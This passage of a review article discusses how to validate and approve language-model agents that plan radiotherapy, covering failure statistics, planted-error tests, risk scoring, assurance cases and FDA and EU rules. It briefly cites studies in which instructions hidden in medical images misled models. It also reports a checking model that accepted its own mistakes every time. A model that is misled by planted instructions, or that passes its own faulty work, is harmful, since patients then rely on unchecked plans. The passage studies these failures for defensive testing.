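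Prediction alone was a weak baseline, though. For the femoral heads, the network's predictions were within about 3 percentage points of the clinical doses, yet the plans made from those predictions exceeded the clinical doses by 15 to 17 points. So the predictions were reasonable, but the optimiser failed to reach them with the preset weights. The language model could correct this over as many as 20 optimisations, while the version with prediction alone had no further adjustments. Zhu and colleagues did not test a script that raised the weight of any organ whose dose exceeded the prediction and then ran the optimiser again, which might have closed much of the gap.

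Feedback alone is also not enough. Without the written advice on the optimiser, Yang and colleagues' agent produced plans with higher average doses than the clinical plans for seven of the eight organs. The choice of model matters too. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which two of three language models made acceptable cervical plans and the third failed because of hallucinations.

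Together with the RadOncGym and OpenGray results, these studies suggest that the language model contributes, mainly by reaching a good plan in fewer attempts.

The evidence for a separate evaluator is weaker. None of the five studies ran its agent both with and without one, and in RadOncGym an evaluator that could only give advice did not help. Liu and colleagues could run a more direct test on their 30 patients by giving the planner the computed doses and the protocol, letting code decide when to stop, and comparing the resulting plans with their existing ones.

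## What validation and approval require

Comparing an agent's plans with clinical plans measures how good its typical plan is. A clinic also needs to know how often the loop produces a plan that should never reach a patient, and whether the reviewer gets a warning when it does. Measuring this requires tests designed around the ways the loop can fail. The evaluator can miss a fault, the agent can produce a plan for a request that no plan can meet, and two runs on the same patient can give different results.

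Fan and colleagues list six things to evaluate in a medical agent: task performance, process reliability, traceable evidence, safety, clinical usefulness and results at other sites. They argue that strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. They also cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care. Only 5% of those studies used data from real patient care, and 95.4% used accuracy as the main measure.

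### How many cases are enough

A test without failures can still hide a failure rate that it was too small to reveal. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 4,700 cases. The largest comparison with clinical plans, the one in Dallas, had 60 patients. Even if all 60 plans had been safe, one in 20 could still be unsafe in routine use.

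The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a developer has the agent plan treatment for 60 patients, 50 times each, and sees no failure in the 3,000 runs. This is good evidence that chance failures are rare in those 60 patients. But 5% of the clinic's patients could still have anatomy for which the agent always fails, because the test included only 60 people.

Testing the evaluator on plans with planted faults can reduce the number of cases needed for validation. Suppose one in ten of the planner's plans is bad and the evaluator misses no more than 1% of those. Then no more than about one plan in 1,000 will be bad and pass its first check. To support the 1% figure, the evaluator would have to catch all 300 bad plans in a test, far fewer than the 3,000 ordinary cases otherwise needed. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to notice as real ones and the planner produces no more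 bad plans than expected.

### What each stage can establish

| Stage | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How often the evaluator misses known kinds of fault and rejects good plans | Whether it catches faults nobody thought to plant |
| Decision tests | Whether the agent stops when a request is provably impossible | Whether it should stop when experts disagree |
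| Repeated runs | Whether a failure comes from the patient's anatomy or from chance | How other patients would fare |
| Changed wording and missing data | Whether harmless changes alter the plan and harmful ones stop the run | How the agent handles changes outside the test |
| Measurement on the machine | Whether the machine delivers the calculated dose | Whether that dose suits the patient |
| Silent running | How the agent does on current, unselected patients | How reviewers respond to its plans |
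| Supervised use | Effects on workload and on the errors staff notice | How many errors nobody notices |

The planted-error test should report sensitivity (the share of faulty plans the evaluator catches) for each kind of fault, and specificity (the share of good plans it passes). The test should also include faulty plans that the planner itself produced. In Nusrat's calculation tests, one model caught about 99% of planted errors but accepted its own mistake every time.

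Clinics then have to decide how many false alarms a caught error is worth. Fan and colleagues describe a standard measure for this, net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of bad plans the evaluator flags, FP the number of good plans it flags, and n the number of all plans. The last factor is the harm of a needless check relative to the benefit of catching a bad plan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are bad, and the evaluator flags 80 of them along with 90 good ones. If catching a bad plan is worth 19 needless checks, the net benefit is 0.080 − 0.090/19, or 0.075. Giving every plan a detailed check by hand scores only 0.053. If catching a bad plan is worth 99 needless checks, the evaluator scores 0.079 and checking everything scores 0.091. So the same evaluator could be worth using to screen for minor faults but not for dangerous ones. (The example assumes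 that the detailed check finds every fault, which is optimistic.)

Decision tests need requests with known answers, like those in *OpenGray*. A developer should include the clinic's own prescription forms and limits in these tests, since an agent may handle a conflict in one format and overlook it in another.

Repeated runs can show whether failures are concentrated in a few patients. Suppose 30 patients get ten runs each, and nine of the 300 plans fail. If all nine belong to one patient, a person should plan that treatment, and the clinic needs a way to recognise similar patients. If nine patients have one failure each, rerunning the loop will usually help, provided a computed check detects the failure. At the Dallas platform's speed and price, the 300 runs would take about 500 hours and cost about $600 in model fees.

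Some test changes to the input should leave the plan essentially unchanged, such as renaming a structure, reordering the columns of the dose table or writing 70.2 Gy as 7,020 cGy. Others should stop the run, such as deleting an organ, supplying another patient's dose table or returning an error in place of a dose. Fan and colleagues recommend testing agents with failed, missing and contradictory tool results. They cite studies in which models elaborated on invented details in patient descriptions instead of questioning them, and in which instructions hidden in medical images misled several models on cancer tasks. The test should record the agent's actions as well as its final plan, because a plan can look acceptable even if the agent used the wrong patient's limits.

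Staff can test deliverability by measuring the agent's plans and the clinical plans for the same patients on the same machine. A small random sample could miss the plans that are hardest to deliver, so it makes sense to also measure the plans with the most monitor units and the smallest beam openings.

In silent running, the agent plans treatment for new patients as they arrive, but nobody uses the plans. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists this among the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for generative AI. Fan and colleagues found that it is still uncommon for medical agents. Staff should finish their own plan before they see the agent's, so that the agent's plan can't influence them. Physicians can then compare the two plans without knowing which is which. A clinic with 600 suitable patients a year would need five years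 to reach 3,000 patients. Several clinics could pool their cases, but each would still have to test the agent with its own software.

Once the agent's plans can reach patients, the clinic should count escalations, rejected commands and changes made by staff, along with reported errors. Reported errors will undercount the actual errors. If reviewers catch only 38% of the errors that reach them, as in the near misses that Gopan and colleagues studied, five reports would mean about 13 errors reached the reviewers. Radiation injuries can take months or years to appear, so patient outcomes will reveal problems late. The clinic should therefore decide in advance what would make it suspend the agent, such as a single unsafe plan that arrived without a warning.

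### Choosing what to test first

Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for ranking the ways a process can go wrong. AAPM's Task Group 100 adapted it for radiotherapy in a 2016 report. A team maps the steps of the process and lists how each could fail. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to go undetected. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number.

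On the task group's scales, an occurrence score of 1 means that a failure occurs in about one case in 10,000, and a score of 10 means that it occurs in more than 5% of cases. A detection score of 1 means that about one failure in 10,000 goes unnoticed, and a score of 10 means that more than 20% do. The scores below are invented, but two draw on published results. In the study by Court and colleagues, physicists missed 8 of 20 wrong margins, which gives a detection score of 10. Three of SAGE's 68 plans failed to cover the target, which gives an occurrence score of 9.

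| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Undetected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone enters the wrong margin | 6 | 8 | 10 | 480 |
| The same, with a computed check of the margin | 6 | 8 | 3 | 144 |
| Hot spot in tissue that nobody outlined | 5 | 7 | 10 | 350 |
| Last plan fails to cover the target | 9 | 9 | 4 | 324 |
| The same, with code that blocks the export | 9 | 9 | 2 | 162 |

The table shows where a simple check would help most, but the products of its scores don't measure risk. A common, mild failure scored 10 for frequency, 3 for severity and 8 for detection has the same product as a rare, catastrophic one scored 3, 10 and 8. Severe failures therefore deserve attention whatever their product. The detection scale also stops at a 20% miss rate, so an error that reviewers miss a quarter of the time scores the same as one they always miss.

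The method also depends on the team thinking of what could go wrong, and lists made for human planners leave out some failures that can occur in an agent loop. A team should add, for example, a rejected plan that reaches the physician without notice of the rejection, an old dose reported as new, a lesson retrieved from an outdated protocol, and a model that changes overnight.

Ding and colleagues describe a study in which a language model sorted 254 incident reports into standard categories for a quantitative risk assessment, and they expect agents to carry out failure mode analysis themselves. This could save a lot of reading. But incident reports contain only the errors that someone noticed, and a model that fails to detect one of its own weaknesses is unlikely to include it in the analysis.

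### An assurance case for the loop

An assurance case links test results to a claim about safety. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for systems that use machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces its own argument and evidence.

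Festor and colleagues, some of them from York, applied such methods in 2022 to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four hazards with clinical experts and checked how often the system's recommendations for past patients were hazardous. The system made fewer hazardous decisions than the patients' clinicians had for three of the four hazards, and the difference for the fourth was not significant. They then retrained the system to maximise a modified score, which made it safer still.

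A hospital that uses a commercial language model can't complete every stage of AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components. It has no access to the training data and can't retrain the model, so the two middle stages, data management and model learning, yield almost no evidence. The safety argument therefore has to rest on the requirements, the tests and the controls around the model.

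One example of a claim is that, for prostate patients at one clinic and with fixed versions of the model and software, the loop marks any unsafe plan it passes to the reviewer. Here, a plan is unsafe if it misses a hard goal, relies on a wrong prescription, margin or outline, or puts a harmful dose where no goal applies. The argument for this claim needs five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
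|---|---|---|
| Code marks every plan that misses a listed hard goal | Tests with plans just inside and outside each limit, and a second dose calculation | Both dose programs may share the same faulty beam data |
| The listed goals, prescription and margins match the physician's directive | Computed comparison, and confirmation by a physicist before planning | Wishes the physician never wrote down |
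| The outlines are correct | Group review before planning | Every later check inherits an outlining error |
| The evaluator marks harmful dose that no goal covers | Planted hot spots outside the outlines | Real faults may look different |
| The mark reaches the reviewer | A test of every way a run can end | A software update could remove the mark |

The fourth is probably the weakest, because it relies on a language model and nobody has published the error rate of a planning agent's evaluator on dose images. Suppose a developer plants 50 hot spots and the evaluator marks 45. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the upper confidence limit is about 20%. If one plan in 100 contains such a fault, up to one plan in 500 could reach the reviewer with the fault unmarked. Planting more faults would narrow the range, but it would help more to have code search all tissue outside the target for any cubic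 centimetre above a set dose. Many of these faults would then count as missed hard goals.

If each of the five claims can fail in one plan in 1,000, the main claim can fail in up to five in 1,000, because the failure rates add up. To reduce that total to one in 1,000 by testing alone, each claim would need a limit of one failure in 5,000 plans, which would take about 15,000 test cases per claim without a failure. Simple code needs less testing because people can inspect its logic and test every boundary.

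A formal proof would be stronger than testing, but Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives such a guarantee for a language-model agent's whole plan. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary text into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2% of the time. The benchmark was not medical, but these results are a good reason for a person to confirm the list of goals before any code relies on it.

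### Approval in the United States

In the US, an agent that plans radiotherapy from a patient's scans is a medical device, even if a physician reviews every plan. Under FDA's current, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for health professionals must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations rather than a specific treatment directive, and must let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

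The guidance's first example of a device is software that uses CT or magnetic resonance images to create a radiotherapy plan for a professional to review. This software fails the first three criteria. SAGE's language model receives only text, but the whole system produces a specific plan from the patient's scan, so it would probably count as a device too.

FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if that antibiotic is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other criteria. The same applies to software that drafts a treatment plan, including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. If that software also analysed brain scans, FDA would regulate it as a device. A planner-evaluator loop for drugs could therefore reach clinics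 with much less official scrutiny than one for radiotherapy, although no dose calculation exists to catch its mistakes.

The FDA puts radiotherapy planning software in class II, its middle risk category. Manufacturers usually get a new product cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *TPLC* page for this type of software lists 50 findings of equivalence, seven of them for the company RaySearch. It also lists 34 recalls and, for 2021 to 2025, 143 reports of problems. Eight of the reports involved a dose calculation error and five an unintended radiation exposure. Cleared software still fails from time to time, and a planning agent would inherit those faults from the software it operates.

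The FDA has cleared the MD Anderson Cancer Center's Radiation Planning Assistant. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, gives its intended use as planning radiotherapy for cancers of the head and neck, cervix and breast, and for metastases to the brain. It works with one version of the treatment-planning software Eclipse. An agent's clearance would presumably have similar limits, and its test cases would have to match them.

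There is no public record of a cleared planning agent that runs on a language model, or of a published prospective test of one. The FDA list doesn't show which products contain a language model, so such an agent could be on it. The nearest generative products are in diagnosis. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) names two tools that draft chest X-ray reports and received FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but doesn't authorize sale.

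The rules for generative AI devices may change. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that describes an approach modeled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would have to pass benchmark tests, then a clinical confirmation. Scrutiny would depend on how autonomous the device is and how much harm a wrong output could do (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

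For a planning agent, that exchange would be risky if monitoring meant waiting for reviewers to report errors, because reviewers miss so many. It would be more reasonable if the manufacturer kept planting errors and measuring how many the evaluator and the reviewers caught. The paper sets no requirements and has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Manufacturers have also lost one source of advice on clinical evidence, because FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026 (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

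### Approval in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts machines that deliver therapeutic radiation in class IIb, its second-highest class, together with products that control them or directly influence their performance. Planning software normally falls into the same class. The manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. A hospital may make and use its own device without this certificate under certain conditions. For example, it must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it may not pass the device on to another institution. This exemption could matter for planning agents because hospital research groups built several of them.

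The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The duties cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The oversight rules specifically mention people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The second date applies to a planning agent. Manufacturers must still follow the device rules in the meantime.

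### When the vendor replaces the model

Most of these agents run on a model that another company hosts and can replace. Fan and colleagues warn that commercial models may change without notice. A new version could be better on average but worse at something the loop depends on, such as returning priorities in the right format or detecting a missing organ. Test results from the old version would no longer apply.

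US rules allow a manufacturer to get some updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

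This fits a planned update better than an unexpected one. The manufacturer could specify that any successor must catch all 300 planted faults, pass the decision tests and match the old model in repeated runs. But it would be asking permission to use a model that doesn't exist yet and may have weaknesses the tests don't cover. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept a plan that defines the new model only by the tests it must pass.

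It is safer to have a contract that keeps the approved version available until the next one has been fully tested. The program should check the version before every run and not start if it has changed. Running an open model on the hospital's own computers, as SAGE does, removes the problem, but none of the five open models in Nusrat's tests of calculation checking was among the best.

A vendor could also change the service without changing the version name. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. One way to detect such a change is to give the evaluator 20 new faulty plans every morning. If it normally catches 99% of them, it will miss two or more on only 1.7% of mornings. If its true rate drops to 90%, that rises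 to 61%, so the clinic would probably notice within two days. A drop to 97% could go unnoticed for weeks.

### When the memory keeps growing

An agent's plans can change as its memory grows, even if the model and code stay the same. If the Dallas platform kept adding lessons to its memory during clinical use, its plans could change without an update notice.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that change control plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The manufacturer still has to describe the changes in advance, and a description such as "the agent learns from every case" is too open-ended to test. A workable plan could limit new lessons to certain tumour sites and settings, and forbid any lesson that alters a dose limit or an escalation rule.

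New lessons could also wait in a separate store until the next scheduled release. A physicist would review them, and code would compare them with the current protocol. The clinic would then test the whole batch by running the agent on a fixed set of patients with the old memory and with the new one. Those patients must never contribute lessons, or the test would become easier with each release. One pass of the Dallas platform over 60 patients would take about 100 hours and cost about $120, so a monthly release is feasible. Fan and colleagues want every memory entry to have a version and a traceable source, which would also let the clinic return to the previous release if something went wrong.

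The EU's AI Act treats such changes similarly. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and documented do not count as one. The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later decisions. This rule is meant to prevent feedback like the Dallas platform's self-reinforcing confidence scores.

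If 20 clinics used the same product but each added lessons to its own separate memory, they would soon have 20 different systems, and a good result at one would be weak evidence about the others. A shared memory would keep the systems identical, but a false lesson from one clinic could then affect patients at all 20. The manufacturer would also have to make sure that no lesson contained information about an identifiable patient.
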